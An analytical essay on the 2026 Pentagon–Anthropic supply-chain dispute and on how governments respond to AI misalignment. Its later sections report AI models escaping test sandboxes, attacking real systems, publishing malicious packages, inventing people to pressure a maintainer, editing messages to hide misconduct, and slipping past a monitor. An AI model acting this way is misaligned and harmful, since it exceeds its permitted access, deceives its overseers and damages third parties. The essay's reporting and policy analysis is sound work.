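American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine rather than a person decides to attack.

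In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon AI contract.

The Pentagon held that the law and the elected government should decide what the military does, and that no supplier should have a veto. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company did not want to second-guess military operations. He said that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with Americans' data. The company also objected on moral grounds, saying that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

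Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

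### Two laws and a social media post

Hegseth relied on two laws. One, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from its national security systems. It covers only threats from "an adversary", as does the Pentagon's standard contract provision. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions listed "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements" as the likely culprits.

The other is the 2018 law that officials also used against Acronis and DeepSeek. Its definition covers sabotage or manipulation by any person and does not mention an adversary, so it was easier to apply to an American company.

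Hegseth's post went further than either law, barring every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A company that sold boots to the army, for example, could not have used Claude to do its accounts. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this, but Hegseth had not withdrawn the order by late August.

Some agencies began dropping Claude on the day of the announcement. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A preliminary injunction on 26 March stopped much of this, but not the designation under the 2018 law.

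### The government's argument

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the Pentagon's risk analysis. It is four pages long and dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

Michael first argued that contract restrictions going beyond the law would give Anthropic an "operational veto". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the restrictions. If that is accurate, it is the most worrying fact in support of the government's case, because a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission in an emergency. But Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or enforce the restrictions technically. If a commander had ignored them, Claude would have kept working, and the commander would have faced a legal dispute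 afterwards.

Michael also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. This fear of remote shutdown turned out to be unfounded. Anthropic gave evidence that it only delivers the model to the Pentagon or a contractor and cannot access it afterwards. The government offered nothing to contradict this. Michael left the claim out of his next declaration, a week later, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

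The confusion may have come from the commercial version of Claude, which has safeguards that can sometimes intervene during use. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each request, but the monitor cannot interfere with the model, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

The government then focused on future versions of Claude and objected to values that Anthropic might train into them. Its lawyers warned that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a model before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". A model altered in this way would have a hidden loyalty to its maker. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reports a similar concern at a hearing on 30 July about undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality.

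Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found this persuasive because the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. Testers have often missed planted behaviour in experiments, which could have given the government a serious argument. But that argument would have applied equally to Anthropic's competitors, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

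To single out Anthropic, the government therefore had to argue that the company was less trustworthy than others. Michael complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. An unnamed executive had made the remark in question to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. At an appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This was a better reason for concern, since a supplier that has refused two uses could refuse a third.

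The government also had to show that no milder measure would work. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government's lawyers replied that cancelling its own contracts would not remove Claude from products that other contractors sold to the military. The point is reasonable, but Michael did not mention it in his analysis, and Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with subcontractors.

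### How a maker keeps control

The dispute over remote shutdown drew attention away from the control Anthropic did have. An AI developer can limit how a customer uses its model in several ways, and a customer who blocks one may still be exposed to another.

A military analyst might want to use a model to search millions of Americans' phone records. If the contract is the only safeguard, the model does the search, and the maker can sue or decline to renew the contract if it finds out. If the model runs on the maker's own computers, the maker may notice the search and cut the analyst off. If the maker has trained the model to refuse such requests, it will do so even on a computer with no outside connection. The maker can also withhold the next version. That wouldn't stop the current search, but it would leave the military with an ageing model while its rivals get better ones.

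Anthropic had control over Claude Gov through the contract, the model's training and future versions, but it could not access the model while it was running. Its position was closer to that of DeepSeek, which cannot access downloaded copies of R1, than to that of Kaspersky, which constantly updated its software.

Refusals that come from training inconvenience government users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which was trained for the general public and refused some of the agency's requests as it would have refused anyone's. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The government cited the episode as grounds for distrust, but nothing in the court record suggests that Anthropic meant to obstruct the CDC.

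A buyer can reasonably want to avoid all these kinds of control, whatever the maker's motives. The Pentagon could do so by choosing another supplier, and within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide it with AI. An analysis in Lawfare took roughly this view, accepting that the government had some cause to worry about whether its supply of Claude was reliable but concluding that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

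### Opposite rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. The lawsuit over the 2010 law, the presidential order and Hegseth's post went to Lin in San Francisco. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

Lin held that the 2010 law concerns covert acts and hacks, and that openly insisting on contract terms is neither. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Her evidence included the timing of the measures and Hegseth's announcement, in which he accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the assessment instead.

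A few days later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports. The designation under the 2018 law was still in force, so the statement was legally correct, though it sounded defiant. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had declined to suspend the designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict.

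On 25 September the same court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for its view that Claude posed a risk the law covers, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) how the majority decided the central question, whether the 2018 law requires bad intent. The majority decided that it does not, so what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it. The law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use, and the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it.

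This reading makes some sense. If software stops working in the middle of a battle, the soldiers who depend on it are in equal danger whether its maker is a spy or has moral objections. But Judge Karen Henderson pointed out in her dissent that, under this reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable would count as a supply-chain risk. A mapping company that licensed its data for navigation but not for choosing targets could qualify. Henderson thought Congress had meant deceptive acts of subversion, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly.

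The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, attributing the designation to the company's refusal to accept contract terms rather than to its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The judges did not split entirely along party lines. President Joe Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed both judges in the majority, but Henderson, who was not in the majority, is also a Republican appointee.

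Neither court can overrule the other, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the 2018 law even though its designation of Anthropic under the 2010 law was unlawful. A government lawyer had said that the Pentagon planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September (Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised military contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely. If many do so out of caution, they will bring about part of the boycott that Hegseth had no authority to order.

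Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

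### What the Pentagon was suspicious of

The Pentagon may have distrusted Claude's trained behaviour, distrusted Anthropic, or used the designation to get better terms. These motives can coexist, but each would lead officials to act differently.

Officials who feared that Anthropic would secretly poison its models should not have wanted a new contract with it, because a saboteur would sign a clause allowing all lawful uses and then ignore it. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The threat to use the Defense Production Act is just as hard to explain, because the Act would have forced Anthropic to supply the models that officials later described as a danger. News outlets also reported in April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using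 Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

All this fits bargaining much better. Hegseth named the penalty in advance, set a deadline and imposed the penalty when the deadline passed. Critics who say he punished Anthropic over a contract dispute are right about how the designation came about. The Commerce Department let Kaspersky respond before banning its software, but Anthropic learned the grounds for its designation only after it had sued.

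Some distrust of the company was probably also sincere. The supplier had refused officials on principle and taken the argument to the newspapers, and they could reasonably doubt it would cooperate next time. That doubt would justify buying from someone else, and perhaps asking contractors to do the same for the most sensitive systems, but it does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

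The government's case relied least on suspicion of the model itself. The government objected to moral judgments that Anthropic might train into Claude, but this was a fear of what the company would do deliberately, and it became prominent only after the claim about remote shutdown had failed. The Pentagon had tested Claude before using it and had begun an audit for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it did not base the designation on a finding from either.

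Two remarks came closer to a concern about unintended behaviour. Michael wrote that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, though a model already installed does not change. At the May hearing, Katsas said that even setting aside the talk of a kill switch, the Pentagon would still be worried because "the model is unpredictable". Every large AI model is unpredictable, so this is a reason for caution with all of them rather than for excluding one supplier.

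Amodei had made a similar point to the Pentagon during the negotiations. He said that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon could fairly reply that the military should judge for itself whether a weapon is reliable enough to use. But it treated Anthropic's restrictions as the threat, even though Anthropic was warning that the tool itself might act against its user's intentions.

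## Whether the suspicion extends to AI systems' own goals

Amodei warned the Pentagon that Claude might do things its user had not asked for, but officials were more worried about Amodei himself. In principle, a government used to distrusting technology should take such a warning seriously. Rival states already guard against tools that act against their users, and a misaligned AI system is such a tool, whoever made it. The agencies that test foreign products could also test domestic AI systems, and the government could remove a misaligned model under the same powers it used to remove Kaspersky from federal computers. If this argument is right, extending suspicion from a rival's routers to domestic AI would be a small step.

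### Why the step may be larger than it looks

Existing laws mostly address threats from enemies. Executive Order 13873, the basis of the ban on Kaspersky's sales, applies only to products linked to a foreign adversary, so it doesn't cover an American model, however badly the model behaves. The 2018 law that officials used against Acronis, DeepSeek and Anthropic is broader, and the D.C. Circuit has held that it does not require bad intent. But it covers only sabotage or manipulation by a person. Nobody manipulated the convoy software that learned to understate fuel shortages, so that software would probably fall outside the law. Congress could close this gap with a one-sentence amendment.

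Security agencies are used to looking for a culprit, but when an AI system acquires a goal by accident, they have no suspect to watch or informant to recruit.

Even so, states have guarded against dangers from their own side during a rivalry. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, because an ally or a rogue officer might otherwise use one without permission. But the Cold War may have weakened a later precaution. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would slow a launch, though the Air Force denied it.

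Changing suppliers could reduce the risk but may not eliminate it, because the next model can also misbehave. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), an article from a Washington security think tank, cites British tests published that July in which every leading model cheated or tried to. Some models do behave worse than others. When Anthropic tested several of its own models in a simulation of a real incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

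The hardest objection to answer is that a state may need the suspect system to keep up with its rival. Suppose officials restrict a product whenever the expected harm of keeping it exceeds the harm of doing without it. If a compromised router would do 100 units of harm and replacing it would do 2, they should replace it once the chance that it is compromised passes 2%. If a misaligned AI model would also do 100 units of harm, and delaying it would do 2 in calm times, the same 2% threshold applies. With a rival close behind, the delay might do 20 units of harm, and officials would act only once the chance of misalignment passed 20%. Rivalry gives them more reason to suspect the foreign router, but in this example it also means the probability of misalignment must be ten times as high before they delay the domestic model.

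One reply is that a misaligned system is a poor weapon. An army that runs out of fuel because its software hid the shortage has gained no advantage over its enemy, so its generals have good reason to complain. This is convincing for failures that show up in daily use, but less so for a system that works very well for years and fails only in rare circumstances, because its users will have come to depend on it by then.

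### What governments have put in writing

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated American and foreign models differently. It called for testing leading American models mainly for whether they could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and other weapons, while its assessments of rivals' models would also consider backdoors. The plan left concerns about how the models themselves behave to researchers, calling for work on controlling and interpreting AI because the military can't easily rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict.

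*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register and signed by Trump on 2 June, gives security agencies a larger role. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are powerful enough to need special attention. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The order does not mention loss of control, the usual term for humans becoming unable to direct or stop an AI system.

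The order also directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into a computer. If an agent broke in without instructions, prosecutors might have nobody to charge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. Both descriptions assume that a person is in charge of the AI.

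Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order and a presidential memorandum of 6 June as a turn towards caution after companies had been left fairly free to act as they chose. Policy did become more cautious about hacking ability. A reporter interviewed by PBS said that the release of Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year had changed the administration's attitude because the model was unusually good at cyberattacks. Officials were afraid of who might use it.

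The new arrangements may also have made official testing less visible. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), officials told the Commerce Department's testers to stop publishing while the order took effect. The testers published assessments of Chinese models in July, so either the halt was short or it did not cover those models.

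California has gone further than the federal government. A state law signed in September 2025 requires large AI developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. Some kinds of deception by a model count as incidents, but loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Legislators wrote the law to deal with the dangers of AI itself, and rivalry with China did little to prompt it.

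In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science ministry, works on loss of control. Ministers changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025 and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. It kept studying whether models might escape human control, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. But AISI is a research organisation rather than a regulator, and it tests leading models with their makers' cooperation.

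China's internet regulator, which summoned Nvidia over the H20, also oversees the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. The second version, published in September 2025, warns that AI could escape human control and makes preventing this one of its principles. It describes the danger more plainly than Trump's order does. But the framework is only guidance, and Beijing does not appear to have held back a Chinese model because of goals the model might have developed.

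Washington has forced an American company to withdraw its models, but for a different reason. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop exporting them and to keep all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that officials feared Chinese or Russian intelligence services would get hold of the models and use them for cyberattacks. The officials thought they had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the flaw was minor and that it could comply with the order only by shutting down both models for everyone.

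Two weeks later the government let some American operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, as DW reported. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Neither explanation would have anything to do with what Mythos 5 might do on its own.

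### Models that attacked real systems

That question became more pressing in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test. The models were supposed to solve a cybersecurity exercise on computers with no internet access, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 hacking actions in five days. The damage was limited, but CNAS points to evidence that OpenAI did not know what its models had done until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack.

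Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

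In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that nothing around them was real. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers reran the worst incident from various points, adding clues that the targets were real, and Mythos 5 usually attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

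UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and that in 10 runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that ordinary users would have faced. It found no resulting harm.

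The British researchers later replayed the scenario in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the worst, so a government could not have avoided the problem by banning Anthropic.

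It is debatable whether these models had goals of their own. Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and no attempt to hide anything. In the British test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier messages to look harmless after someone challenged them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But the deception still served the exercise the testers had set. The models seem to have given too much weight to finishing the task and too little to anyone in the way. This is misalignment, because nobody intended them to have these priorities, but it is milder than an AI having a secret project of its own, and no foreign government had any part in it.

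### How governments responded

After OpenAI's models broke into another company, Washington reacted far more gently than it had to foreign products. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, a White House official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The next day, 24 July, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, partly because the models might contain malware, although DHS had no known case of a DeepSeek model breaking into anything.

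The comparison is a little unfair, because DeepSeek's app sends data to China, and one of the two OpenAI models was not yet on the market, so agencies had no copies to remove. It is fairer to compare how officials treated a single model, Mythos 5, at two different times. In June they forced it offline within days because foreigners might misuse it. In late July, after they had lifted the order, Mythos 5 attacked real people without any foreigner telling it to, and no comparable order seems to have followed.

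Trump told reporters in late July that his administration was considering controls, but that he didn't want to restrict American companies so much that "we come in second to China". The White House was then finishing the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. The final version, presented to companies in early August, had no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CNAS adds that the government had no oversight of models a company uses only internally, although one of the models that escaped was unreleased.

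The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let DHS intervene, including by ordering a shutdown, when a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. DHS removed Kaspersky, Acronis and DeepSeek from civilian agencies, so the bill would apply a security agency's power to domestic AI, much as expected under the argument for extension. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wanted companies to submit their most powerful models to the NSA before release. He had proposed this before OpenAI's disclosure and cited the incident as further support.

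These bills are the best American evidence that the suspicion extends to AI systems' own goals, but they are only proposals. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress in September as divided and inactive on AI, and thought it was unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious disaster.

Britain's response was more like its inspection of Huawei than its ban on the company. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert, disabled its staff's access to the most capable models and published an account that was frank about its own mistakes. It then spent months studying why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats the alignment failure and the weak security around the test as separate problems. AISI could do this work partly because it has about $88 million a year, according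 to CNAS, compared with roughly $10 million for its American counterpart. Britain did not restrict the model, and it advised businesses to follow its cybersecurity agency's guidance on ordinary precautions.

Experts interviewed by Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, argued that such familiar precautions can largely control AI agents. An agent without internet access could not have pestered a software maintainer, whatever its goal. But somebody has to notice when the precautions fail. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do. OpenAI's late discovery supports this, and so does a test in which Anthropic ran new monitoring software on its own incidents. The software missed the worst incident because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to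 classify the targets as simulated.

Beijing had less to decide, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China. It is still unknown how Beijing would treat a Chinese model that did the same.

### Calls for human control

Some people who want tighter control of AI have borrowed ideas from security work. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's influence. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that he also wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task. American agencies expanded their insider-threat programmes after the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, partly to catch employees working for foreign powers. Like the monitoring that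 Banerjee and Aarne recommend for AI, these programmes work whether the insider is a spy or merely careless.

Rivalry helped to create this method, but it doesn't seem to be why Nadella recommended it. Microsoft sells AI to companies that would lose money if an agent deleted their records, which is enough reason to recommend it. Commercial reasons are probably also enough to explain the draft code of conduct that Microsoft published for its own models in September. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models would have to accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than get around a rule. The code quite directly addresses the behaviour seen that summer, but Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

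The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would restrict domestic models more than any other measure mentioned here. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Rivalry did not prompt this bill either, and its main effect on the debate has been to let opponents call it a gift to Beijing.

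On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also published a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Guterres speaks for an organisation that includes both rivals, and his plan depends on their setting the rivalry aside. If the plan succeeds, it will be evidence that states can become alert to misalignment, but little evidence that rivalry made them alert.

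A survey of American officials is better evidence that people in security work are worried. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the people surveyed work or have worked for the Defense Department. Dozens is a small number for such a large government, and the survey doesn't show whether experience with foreign threats led them to this view. But it makes it hard to argue that defence officials haven't heard of the problem.

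### Competition as a reason to go faster

American leaders have usually mentioned China when rejecting calls for caution. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that Trump called off the signing of his AI security order on 21 May because he did not want anything "to get in the way of that lead". The version he signed twelve days later gave the government 30 days to examine a new model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, said officials had cut this from 90 days, and praised the change because "in the AI race, every day counts". If he is right, worry about the race reduced the government's time to test each model by two months.

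Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a New York audience in June that the "biggest risk" of AI was China surpassing the United States, according to an article republished by Senator Banks's office (2026). In September Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins, and called those asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

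Commentators made the same case as Trump, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. A paper from the American security think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. A reader who accepts this will see a warning about misalignment as something an enemy would like Americans to believe, and will distrust it for the same reason they distrust a Chinese router.

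Chinese officials and commentators have been just as suspicious of the Americans. Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the exchange. Experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. They had some grounds for this, because a plan that slows both countries but denies chips only to China would preserve the American lead. But their suspicion also gave them a reason to dismiss the part of the essay about AI escaping control.

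The argument from competition is partly sound. If the United States stopped and China did not, a Chinese company might build an equally misaligned system a year later, and nobody would be safer. Amodei accepts this, and Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he would support a pause only if other countries, including China, also stopped and inspectors could verify it. Verification is necessary because the countries distrust each other, but that distrust also makes it harder to arrange. Verification might well involve checks on where AI chips are and how they are being used, and China's regulator objected to roughly that when it summoned Nvidia.

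But this is an argument against pausing alone, and officials have also applied it to much less burdensome measures. It would barely slow companies down to report when a model breaks into someone else's computers, or to let the government test the models they use internally while they run their own tests. Trump's claim that China has "virtually no controls" is also wrong as stated, since China regulates public AI services quite heavily, though it is closer to the truth about controls on misalignment.

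Some of the enthusiasm for the race came from companies that would profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it partly to a 2021 report by a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with many members from the industry. The commission warned about China's progress and asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and China's AI companies are real competitors. But officials who would want evidence from Huawei that a backdoor was harmless have often taken the industry's word about the race.

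### Will rival states notice?

Some authors expect rivalry to make states watch for misalignment, beginning with the other side's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would see a rival's loss of control over a very powerful AI as a threat to its own survival, and might sabotage the rival's project to prevent it. The fear is reasonable, because an escaped AI would not be confined to one country. It also fits the habits of intelligence agencies, which already spy on foreign projects. But the argument better explains why Washington would worry about a Chinese model than why it would worry about an American one. No government is known to have sabotaged an AI project out of this fear.

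Others hope to persuade security officials by starting from the rivalry they already understand. In June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the House committee that deals with China that the United States was in two races (Beall, 2025). One is with China for commercial and military advantage. The other is towards artificial superintelligence, and it gets less attention because nothing like it has happened before. CNAS has since followed its article on the July incident with *Sovereign Agents*, a report on how humans might irreversibly lose control of AI. Both Beall and CNAS show that people trained to think about foreign threats can take the threat from AI itself seriously. Their choice to make the case suggests that they didn't expect their colleagues to see it unaided.

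Pessimists think rivalry changes what officials want to believe. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once an administration treats technological primacy as a matter of national security, it sees slowing down as the danger. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) finds a contradiction even in Amodei's position, because AI powerful enough to decide the contest between the United States and China may also be too powerful for the winner to control. In an interview for CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the premise that whoever first builds human-level AI will rule the world.

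A state might also see the danger clearly and accept it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in their race scores 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. The variable e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind losing, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

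Suppose two teams are level, each with a 50% chance of winning and a 90% chance that its AI would be safe. One team could skip some tests. This would raise its chance of winning to 70% but lower the chance that its AI is safe to 70%. Its expected scores are:

Keep testing: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − e)

Skip tests: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 × (1 − e)

With no enmity, testing scores 0.90 and skipping tests scores 0.76, so the team keeps testing. With full enmity, testing scores 0.45 and skipping tests scores 0.49, so the team skips the tests even though it knows that this raises the overall chance of disaster from 10% to 24%. Bessent's remark about the biggest risk, taken literally, implies an enmity (e) of 1 or higher. Real officials are less consistent than the team in the model, and the model leaves out the possibility of a deal between the teams. Still, it shows that better information about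 misalignment might not be enough to make a hostile state careful.

The optimists can point to the bugged typewriters in Moscow, which the Americans found only after an ally had discovered a bug in its own equipment. The incidents of 2026 have likewise given governments examples of misalignment, and Anthropic has published the full record of its worst incident for others to study. But the NSA could respond to its discovery by flying in new typewriters, which did not help the Soviet Union catch up.
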